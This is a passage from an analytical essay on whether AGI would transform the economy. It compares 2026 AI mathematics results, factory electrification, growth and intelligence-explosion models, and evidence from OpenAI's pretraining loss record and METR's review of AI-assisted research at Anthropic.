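Part of the increase from ten to 372 came from trying more problems. theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, repeated a rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get the ten in August, a success rate of 2%. If the rumour is right, the 37-fold increase came from eight times as many attempts and a success rate almost five times as high. Comparing the success rates is unreliable, however, because they depend on which problems the company chose. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement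 with a rate of 45%.

A fivefold improvement in two months is still very fast, but much of it could be a threshold effect, since a single mistake can ruin a long proof, just as it could ruin the 20-step task described earlier.

The methods in the proofs also look familiar. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that built on it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". The October result on the zeta function introduced one new tool, but its main contribution was to make two existing methods work together. These proofs are new combinations in Schumpeter's sense.

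A threshold therefore seems a more likely explanation than a new kind of system, but it doesn't require steady underlying progress. METR found that OpenAI's prediction loss fell unusually fast in 2026, which suggests that the models were improving faster than before. A threshold would have made that acceleration look even more abrupt.

### Is mathematics a special case?

Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to transform because a proof needs neither experiments nor customers. A drug company, by contrast, has to test a new drug on patients, and a carmaker has to find buyers. Failed attempts at a proof also don't hurt anyone. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 problems, whereas a surgeon or an airline could not safely fail that often.

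Machine checking adds to the advantage. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do this checking because it takes so many steps. An AI system that writes its proofs in Lean can have each attempt checked without waiting for a person, and developers can train the system on the outcomes of those checks. If machine checking drove the results of 2026, similar jumps should be most likely in fields with equally quick and reliable checks, such as parts of programming, and much less likely in management or medicine.

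Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Wei stressed that olympiad proofs run to several pages and are hard to verify, yet OpenAI's model won its medal by writing them in ordinary language. More than half of the October papers had no Lean code. OpenAI may have used automatic checks in training, but its model could evidently do good mathematics without producing a machine-checked proof.

Computer-checked proofs also still need some human checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, explains that the computer checks whether a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement is the right one. The post gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The two-line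 version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and the two sides are equal when all three are 0.

A Lean expert would spot that mistake at once. A statement of the Hodge conjecture is harder to check because it needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was much easier, since Lean's standard library already had a trusted definition of the zeta function. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result.

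Mathematical results need users if they are to matter to anyone besides mathematicians. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He expects some eventually, once mathematicians understand the new ideas well enough to apply them, or leave that to AI as well. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* protests against a Caltech event where people prompt language models to solve research problems. It argues that besides solving problems, mathematicians explain their methods and train successors. Its signatories complain that AI companies take the credit for new theorems and leave others to check them without pay.

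Mathematics is probably unusual in how quickly AI can produce results that everyone accepts, but less unusual in how long people take to use them. The jump of 2026 is good evidence that AI can suddenly become capable of very difficult intellectual work. It is weaker evidence about how soon other fields will follow, although the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow.

### Mathematics on the five tests

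AI in mathematics probably fails the new-principle test, since the systems appear to be improved versions of general language models, and mathematicians used computers to check proofs long before these systems existed. How mathematicians work may be changing more than the technology, because they can now receive a complete proof and look for the explanation afterwards.

It passes the test for a jump ahead of trend more clearly than any other AI case so far. Based on djbinder's list, it equals roughly 35 years or more of progress at the average earlier rate, but that probably falls short of AI Impacts' hundred-year standard.

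Skill at finding proofs has become less scarce. Tim Santens, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, wrote that the discipline "will have to undergo a massive transformation". djbinder compares the shock to what professional Go players felt after AlphaGo, but points out that Go players could keep competing with one another, whereas a theorem needs proving only once. Choosing good problems, explaining proofs and checking definitions may become more valuable, but it is too early to say what will happen to mathematicians' jobs.

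The results reached most areas of mathematics, but they fail the breadth test for now because nobody has put them to practical use. This conclusion does not extend to the general models that produced them.

Famous problems were solved far faster in the second half of 2026 than in any earlier period. Whether mathematics passes the rate-of-progress test depends on what happens when the existing stock of problems runs low. The faster pace could last if AI systems, or people working with them, can pose new questions as fruitful as the old ones. Otherwise, 2026 will look more like a one-off jump.

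## Electric motors in factories and AI in workplaces

A new machine in a factory or an office often raises productivity only after people have changed how they work. Economists' standard example is the electric motor. American manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, but for over thirty years the motors did little to raise productivity. In the 1920s, output per hour in American factories rose by almost three-quarters.

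The economic historian Paul David made the example famous in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), an article on why computers had done so little for productivity. People now use the example in debates about AI, including whether AGI would also take decades to have its main effect.

### A new engine for the old shafts

A typical nineteenth-century factory had a single source of power, such as a steam engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this source turned long metal shafts along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned from morning to night even if only a few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop all the machines in a room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work.

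The first factories to use electric motors changed only the engine. At a textile mill in Connecticut, the owners put motors in the basement near the old steam engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. In Henderson and Clark's terms, this was a modular innovation because only one component changed. It was a sensible choice for owners who already had the shafts and knew their faults. One shoe factory in Maine kept the arrangement until 1962.

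In the 1890s some manufacturers went further and adopted *group drive*, which gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. A department could run while the rest of the factory stood idle, and coal use typically fell by 20–25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5–3% of the cost of a product, so even a 25% reduction saved less than 1% of the total cost. Someone who saw the motor as a cheaper way to turn a shaft could reasonably have called it a minor improvement.

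### A motor on every machine

The larger gains came from *unit drive*, which gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely needed full power at once, so they could share a fairly small motor, whereas separate motors often needed five to seven times as much capacity in total.

In return, unit drive gave managers freedom over the layout of the factory. They could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials travelled a shorter distance. Overhead cranes could reach every part of the floor, and workers could take power tools to a large workpiece instead of hauling it to a machine. Buildings could be lighter because their roofs no longer held up heavy shafting. David and Wright (1999) point out in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the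 buildings could also be single-storey.

In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that powering machinery with electric motors often raised output by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, so the typical gain may have been smaller. Even so, it was many times larger than what a factory could save on coal.

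### Why it took forty years

Devine's figures show how long the change took. The last two columns are indexes in which 1879 equals 100.

| Year | Electric share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour of work | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Electricity drove more than half of factory machinery by 1919, but output per hour had risen only 12% in the previous ten years. It rose 72% in the next ten. The share of electric power was a poor measure of progress because it did not distinguish a motor turning an old shaft from a motor built into a lathe. Devine concludes that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

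Output per unit of capital had halved by 1919. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online summary of David's article, attributes part of this to firms that added motors but kept their old engines and belts as idle capacity, so investing in the new technology made their productivity look worse.

David attributed the delay mainly to the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). A factory built for shafts could run for decades, and its owner had little reason to knock it down. Toolmakers also had to design machines with built-in motors, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. Power companies had to offer cheap electricity, which most manufacturers could not count on until about the time of the war. Architects and engineers had to work out the new layouts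 one site at a time.

Electric motors explain only part of the faster productivity growth in American factories in the 1920s. David and Wright report that total factor productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause. But mass immigration from Europe had also ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier, so employers had a strong reason to use workers better. According to the summary of David's article, differences in motor capacity between industries account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

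### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates several stages that people tend to conflate when they talk about AI progress. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can proceed. The table adds examples from AI and factories.

| Stage | In AI | In factories |
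|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | A reliable motor of more than one horsepower, 1885 |
| Innovation, meaning useful products | A tool that reviews contracts | Lathes with built-in motors |
| Adoption by users | Lawyers learn when to trust the tool | Engineers learn to plan for unit drive |
| Diffusion, which changes organisations and rules | Law firms change whom they hire and how they charge | New factories without shafts |

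A faster pace of invention doesn't speed up the later stages by much, because different people carry them out and face different obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore deny that any level of capability will have sudden effects on the economy. If a company finished an AGI tomorrow, its customers would still have to find uses for it, retrain staff, rewrite contracts and satisfy regulators, which they expect to take decades.

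Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI will have social effects nobody can predict, as cars and social media did, and that they would have preferred to call their essay "AI as Technology". They hold that AI differs in degree from earlier general-purpose technologies, and that people will have time to shape its effects while it spreads.

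A new model is therefore almost irrelevant to whether the thesis is right. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* criticizes readers who came to favor the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them, and adds that a breakthrough should not turn anyone against it either. The evidence that matters is how people use AI. The guide cites a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. Many used it for chores such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

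One of their claims has held up less well. They wrote that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks in which AI could far surpass people, as it does in chess, and that forecasting elections is not one of them. Judging by the results of 2026, research mathematics may well be one.

Some critics accept that AI spreads slowly but still object to calling it "normal". *AI is not normal technology*, a post on LessWrong, agrees that organisations are slow to change but argues that AI may alter what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* observes that when machines replaced muscle, people turned to work that used their brains, and asks what they would turn to if machines replaced those too. Kapoor and Narayanan answer in *AI Snake Oil* that people will move to whatever tasks AI has not yet taken over. That answer holds only while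 enough such tasks remain, so the objection is a good one about the distant future, but it is not evidence about how quickly that future will arrive.

### Could AGI do the adapting itself?

The main argument against a long delay is that much of what slowed the spread of earlier technologies was mental work, which an AGI might do itself. People had to learn how to redesign factories around electric motors, and for decades too few knew how. An AGI could, at least in principle, study how a company works, write the missing software, train the staff and plan the new arrangement.

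The argument is stronger because AI systems can be copied. If one copy learned to reorganise an insurance office, a developer could make that skill available to every insurer at once, whereas each factory engineer in 1905 had to learn separately. New firms could also avoid reorganising by building themselves around AI from the start. Electrification offers some support for this, because power companies found it easier to sell unit drive to firms putting up new buildings than to firms that already had their own generators.

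How long a technology takes to pay off depends on how much has to change around it, so the delay is not always long. The IMF (2025) writes that a general-purpose technology pays off fully only after broad reorganisation, but Devine notes that American factories had earlier switched from water power to steam without much change to their layout.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the technology, so better AI would not remove them. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment designs because of institutional obstacles, although engineers have long known how to modernise it. In legal work, both sides in a dispute may use AI to produce more documents without getting a better result. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a world already full of software has fewer easy gains left.

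This reply is strong for hospitals, courts and airlines, where changes need permission, but weaker for a software company or an advertising agency, which could change its methods quickly. The definition of AGI also matters. A system that only matched the median person would be a poor choice to reorganise a company, because the median person has never done it. Genewein and colleagues expect early AGI to be superhuman at many things. Such a system would be more useful for reorganising a company, but might still lack the authority to do it.

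AI may also spread more slowly than motors did. Old factories wore out, and their owners eventually had to build new ones. According to the online summary, David pointed out that a firm's records and procedures don't wear out in the same way, so the firm never has to replace them just because they are old.

### A billion-dollar job for a thousand dollars

AI is also getting cheaper at a rate that no motor ever approached. Better chips and more efficient methods reduce the cost of running a model as well as the cost of training one. Genewein and colleagues estimate that together they cut the cost of a given task at least fourfold a year. The cost after *t* years is then

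cost = starting cost / 4ᵗ

| Years from now | Cost of a job that takes $1 billion of computing today |
|---|---|
| 2 | $62.5 million |
| 4 | $3.9 million |
| 6 | $244,000 |
| 8 | $15,300 |
| 10 | $954 |

Prices to customers have recently fallen faster still. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another of thirteenfold. Competition between sellers explains part of the drop. At the slower rate, ordinary people could afford work in ten years that only the largest companies can pay for now. Genewein and colleagues call this *cognitive industrialisation* and stress that it doesn't require AI to become more capable.

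If investment in hardware also keeps growing, the total supply of effective computing power would rise ten-billion-fold in a decade. In principle, that would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system, more than there are people on Earth, for every copy that runs today.

These figures assume that recent trends will continue for ten years, which they may not. Much of the new computing power may go into research or into larger models that cost more to run. In contests such as cyber-defence, falling prices lead both sides to use more AI, so neither may save any money. Price cuts also have diminishing returns. If AI makes up 3% of the cost of a service, making it free cuts the cost of the service by only 3%, just as free coal would have done for a factory in 1900.

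### What happens when one step stays slow

The same point applies to time. Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes five of them instant. The worker still needs five hours for the rest, so output can at most double. If AI makes nine hours instant, output can rise tenfold. In general, if AI takes over a share *f* of the work and does it *s* times as fast,

output per worker = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

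where 1 is the output without AI.

| Share of the job AI takes over | AI is ten times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | No limit |

If AI does its share of a job instantly, raising that share from 50% to 90% multiplies output by five, and so does raising it from 90% to 98%. Automating the first 50% only doubles output. This helps explain how Narayanan and Kapoor can be right about today's AI but wrong about some later stage. In their guide, they describe plans for an early-warning system to detect when AI agents cross thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields. They consider crossing these thresholds necessary for such effects, but not always sufficient.

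The formula can overstate the gain in output because it assumes that the human part of the job stays the same size. If the worker in the first example had to spend an extra hour checking the AI's work, six hours would remain and output would rise by only two-thirds. The formula can also understate the gain, since a firm may be able to drop a slow step altogether, as factory owners did with the daily oiling and tightening of belts.

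### From under 1% in a decade to 30% a year

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously, and much of the gap comes from the value they give to *f*. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, published one of the lowest in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took it that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of these within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. He then assumed that AI would cut the cost of each by about 14%:

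gain in productivity = 0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.66% over ten years

This estimate is low because it is based on the assumption that AI will take on few tasks and save little on each, not because of bottlenecks. If all the tasks in that 4.6% became free, the formula for the slow step would still give a gain of only about 5%, compared with 25% if the whole 20% became free. The 23% came from a study of computer vision costs, and AI has become much cheaper and more capable since.

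In 1900, this method would have predicted that electric motors would save factories 0.75% of their costs, since fuel was 3% of costs and motors would save 25% of it. That would have been a good forecast for the following decade, but it would have missed nearly everything that happened in the 1920s, because the method counts only the work that a technology takes over and leaves out what people can do once they reorganise around it.

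Models of explosive growth start from the other end and let AI do all the work. Today, adding machines without adding workers soon brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines could also do the workers' part, an economy could reinvest its output in more of everything it needs to produce:

growth rate = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wears out

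Suppose a dollar's worth of computers and robots produces a dollar of output a year, the economy reinvests 40% of its output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. Output then grows 30% a year and doubles in less than three years. This calculation leaves out land, energy and raw materials, which nobody can reproduce at will. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu weigh nine objections to growth on roughly this scale. They find such growth plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but don't think anyone should be confident of it.

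Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to connect the two extremes in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). In their model, machines take over a growing share of tasks in both production and research, but each task is a weak link that holds back the others. Growth speeds up, but very slowly. Output is 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. They calibrated the model on earlier automation, so it is a good guide if AI takes over tasks at something like the historical pace. An AGI that could do nearly all the remaining mental tasks within a few years would break that assumption.

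None of these models can be used to predict how long the last human steps will remain. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the slowest sector will hold back long-run growth whatever happens elsewhere, which is mathematically correct as long as some essential sector stays slow. People who expect explosive growth are right that this limit disappears if no such sector is left. Over the next decade, it seems much more likely than not that some essential sector will stay slow, because building a house or running a drug trial depends on physical work and legal approval as well as thought.

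### What workplaces looked like in 2026

The number of AI users, like the number of electric motors in 1919, is a poor measure of the technology's effect on work. In slides from 2025, Narayanan notes that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that people used it in only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. If AI made each of those hours 25% more productive, labour productivity would rise by about 0.125–0.875 percentage points. The figures are old by the standards of AI, but the difference between having a tool and working with it is still important.

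In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the *Financial Times* that American productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the annual average of the previous decade. He saw this as a sign that AI was starting to raise productivity. He may be right, but productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and one good year is not enough to distinguish AI's effect from that of other factors.

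By the spring of 2026 the job market had shown little sign of disruption. In May, Kapoor and Narayanan noted in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of the labour market. Growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. Thompson also pointed out that employment and wages were still rising for radiologists, whose work had seemed especially easy to automate. He quoted the AI researcher François Chollet's remark that AI could not yet do any 2022 job from start to finish.

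If AI starts to replace office workers, hiring may slow before anyone is laid off. Factory owners kept their working steam plants but considered electric motors when they put up a new building. An employer can likewise keep the current staff and leave the next vacancy unfilled.

It is often hard to tell how much of a job AI has done alone. In May 2026 Google said that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. An article in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had not said how many attempts the agents needed or exactly what it counted as human help. The article still considered the experiment further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

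AI companies seem to have noticed that customers need help reorganising around AI products. OpenAI now sends engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and with farmers. Detroit Edison did much the same in 1905, when it offered to lend manufacturers motors and plan the installation for free.

### Motors and workplace AI on the five tests

The electric motor meets the new-principle test as a component. The factory as a whole meets it only with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and also changed the links between machines. Workplace AI is mostly at the stage before unit drive. The models may be new in principle, but using a chatbot to draft emails in an otherwise unchanged office is like installing an electric motor in a mill's basement and leaving the rest of the mill as it was.

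Output per hour in American factories rose as much from 1919 to 1929 as it would have in about 42 years at the earlier rate of 1.3% a year, which put them some 32 years ahead of trend. The gain was spread over a decade, so no single step counts as a discontinuity. Workplace AI has produced no comparable increase in productivity so far, even if Brynjolfsson is right about 2025.

Electric motors made skill with shafts and belts obsolete and raised the value of planning a factory well. David and Wright think motors also made experienced, reliable workers more valuable, because a mistake could disrupt a whole electrified plant. If Chollet is right, workplace AI has not yet made any whole occupation obsolete, though it could make it harder to get a first office job.

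Both technologies pass the breadth test. Electric motors spread to almost every branch of manufacturing, and AI already has uses in most kinds of office work, even if people use it for only a small share of their working hours.

The electric motor comes closer than steam to passing the rate-of-progress test. Output per hour in manufacturing grew by 3.1% a year after 1919, up from 1.3%. According to David and Wright, a period of high growth began in these years and lasted into the 1970s, so the change was long but not permanent. Workplace AI fails the test for now, but it could pass later if it took over the slow steps that remain in most jobs or kept producing new inventions for firms to adopt.

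## AI that does AI research

The best reason for putting AGI in a class of its own is that it could improve the process of invention, including the process that produced it. Designing AI is mental work, so a sufficiently capable AI could do it. Electric motors, by contrast, helped factories make more goods but did little to help anyone design a better motor.

### The last invention

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was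 docile enough to tell people how to control it.

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would unquestionably lead to an intelligence explosion, but he didn't compare how quickly the designers would improve with how quickly further improvements would get harder to find. If the difficulty rises faster, an explosion may not follow, even though each designer can find improvements that the previous one couldn't.

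His machine is also far more capable than an AGI that matches the median person, who couldn't do the work of an AI laboratory. But AI could take over AI research without being good at everything. AI Impacts notes that the feedback loop might begin well before people recognise that AI has reached human level in general. In that case, the most revolutionary change could start before AGI arrives.

### How AGI differs from a microscope

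In a 1957 study of how American farmers took up hybrid corn, Zvi Griliches called it "the invention of a method of inventing", a phrase economists use for inventions that help people invent. Hybrid corn was a procedure for crossing inbred lines, which breeders repeated to produce a suitable variety for each region. But the procedure only produced crops, and a better variety of corn did not make the next one easier to breed.

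The microscope was useful in many more fields, but people still had to do most of the work. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, but Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch didn't show that they cause disease until about two centuries later. A laboratory with ten biologists would gain little from a thousandth microscope. AlphaFold 2 is similar because it predicts the shapes of proteins for biologists who have already decided what to study.

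An AGI could take a biologist's place, so a laboratory that wanted more researchers could buy more computing power instead of waiting twenty-five years for people to grow up and finish their training. Unlike a microscope, an AGI could also work on its own successor.

Self-improvement of this kind is not completely new, however. For decades, engineers have used computers to design better chips, which then went into better computers. Chip density still grew at a steady rate, and only because companies kept adding researchers. AI Impacts argues that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate anything. It would take the intelligence explosion more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect this loop to be unusual, or if quantitative models of it implied very fast growth.

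### When research feeds on itself

The standard model of research has only a few parts. Let *A* be the stock of knowledge and *L* the amount of research effort. Then

new knowledge per year = *c* × *A*^p × *L*^q

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* measures how much existing knowledge helps or hinders the search for more. The exponent *q* measures how much extra effort helps. If *q* is 0.5, for example, four times as many researchers make only twice as many discoveries, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work.

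Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge:

growth rate = *c* × *A*^(p−1) × *L*^q

If *p* is below 1, growth slows as knowledge accumulates unless *L* keeps rising. That has been the usual experience with human researchers.

Now suppose AI does the research, and every doubling of *A* doubles the amount of research that AI can do. *L* is then proportional to *A*, and, apart from a constant,

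growth rate = *A*^(p+q−1)

The growth rate rises with *A* if *p* + *q* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. If the sum is 1.2, a 32-fold rise in *A* doubles the growth rate (32^0.2 = 2). If the sum is 0.8, the same rise halves it.

| p + q | Growth rate after a 32-fold rise in knowledge | Time for the next three 32-fold rises, if the first takes four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Half as fast | 8, 16 and 32 years |
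| 1 | Unchanged | 4, 4 and 4 years |
| 1.2 | Twice as fast | 2 years, 1 year and 6 months |

In the bottom row, the waiting times add up to less than eight years, no matter how many there are. Taken literally, this means knowledge becomes infinite in the eighth year. Mathematicians call this *hyperbolic growth*, and it is the original meaning of "singularity" in this debate. Genewein and colleagues expect that in any real system some friction would slow growth long before then, turning the curve into an S, but they say nobody knows where the curve would bend.

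Full automation could still greatly speed up progress if *p* + *q* were below 1, so people are mistaken when they treat a sum below 1 as a reason for calm, as they often do. Suppose that automation multiplied research effort by 100 overnight, with *q* at 0.5 and *p* + *q* at 0.8. Progress would immediately become ten times as fast. It would then slow down, but *A* would rise 100,000-fold before the pace fell back to where it started. This would not be an explosion in Good's sense, but it might seem like one to the people living through it.

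### What the returns have been so far

We can estimate whether *p* + *q* is above or below 1 from a field's past growth. If *p* is below 1 and the field has grown steadily, the sum exceeds 1 exactly when each doubling of research effort has brought more than one doubling of *A*.

By that rule, chips and crops fall on opposite sides in the figures of Bloom and colleagues. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times, or about five doublings of density per doubling of effort. Crop yields less than doubled in forty years while research effort doubled 2.5 to 4.5 times, or only 0.2 to 0.3 doublings of yield per doubling of effort.

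Neither figure applies directly to AI. A chip twice as dense doesn't do twice as much chip research, so chips could have high returns without an explosion. For AI, *A* should measure how much research the existing hardware can do, and outsiders have no good record of that or of the effort that went into raising it.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion). He argues that AI companies have kept up their pace only by using exponentially more resources, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

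### Researchers also need experiments

The model assumes that more AI labour means proportionally more research. But an AI researcher has to test ideas, and tests need chips.

Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI labour grows in proportion to *A* but the supply of chips stays fixed, effort grows only with the square root of *A*. The sum that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down is then *p* + *q*/2 instead of *p* + *q*. If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.8, the sum falls from 1.2 to 0.8, and a field that would have sped up slows down.

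The real limit is probably looser than this. More efficient methods let the same chips run more experiments of a given size, and companies keep buying chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. But the limit could be tighter if labour is a poor substitute for chips, because beyond some point extra researchers would just wait for hardware.

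Some ideas, like the transformer, help large models much more than small ones, so researchers who couldn't enlarge their experiments would miss much of the benefit. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought accepts that this counts against an intelligence explosion but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes much less in a few months than over a decade. He asks the companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

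How much AI could speed up its own development also depends on what it would have to improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public training texts of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. AI can filter old text or write new exercises very quickly, but collecting new information from laboratories or customers takes longer. AI would therefore speed up its own development less if future gains depended on collecting such information. The models in the study were tiny by current standards, and the balance between data and design may be different in large ones.

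### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies usually keep this information secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies to use this measure in shared safety standards.

Pretraining loss is the same prediction loss that the scaling laws describe, measured before a model is trained to reason or follow instructions. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model the first three words and takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gives to "chocolate". The loss is the average of these values over all the tokens. OpenAI used a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The figures below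 are from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last column converts each loss into a number of equally likely options.

| Point on OpenAI's record | Loss | Equally likely choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

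A very small change in the last column accompanied an enormous change in what the models could do. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in five years at the old rate.

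However, "seven times faster" describes a recovery from a near standstill as much as an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less, and the pace of 2026 is at most about twice that.

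*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, explains the recovery without assuming any help from AI. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman had described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then used computing power it hadn't been able to use well. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that other explanations should have to be better, which seems right. If it is true, the decline in loss should slow once the backlog runs out.

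The measurement could also be flawed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, which can alter the score. Raschka says developers are still working out how much code to include in training. A larger share would improve predictions of code even if it didn't improve other abilities.

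Even an accurate loss figure leaves out much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, made a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits.

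Two broader indexes of OpenAI's capabilities show no matching break in early 2026, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

OpenAI's record is therefore good evidence that pretraining started improving quickly again in 2026, but it provides very little evidence about whether AI was responsible. Pachocki thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in quick succession as soon as 2027, as they did in mathematics, but this is a forecast rather than an inference from the curve.

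### How much AI speeds up its own makers

More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic let METR study its research from August to October 2026. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including data on unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

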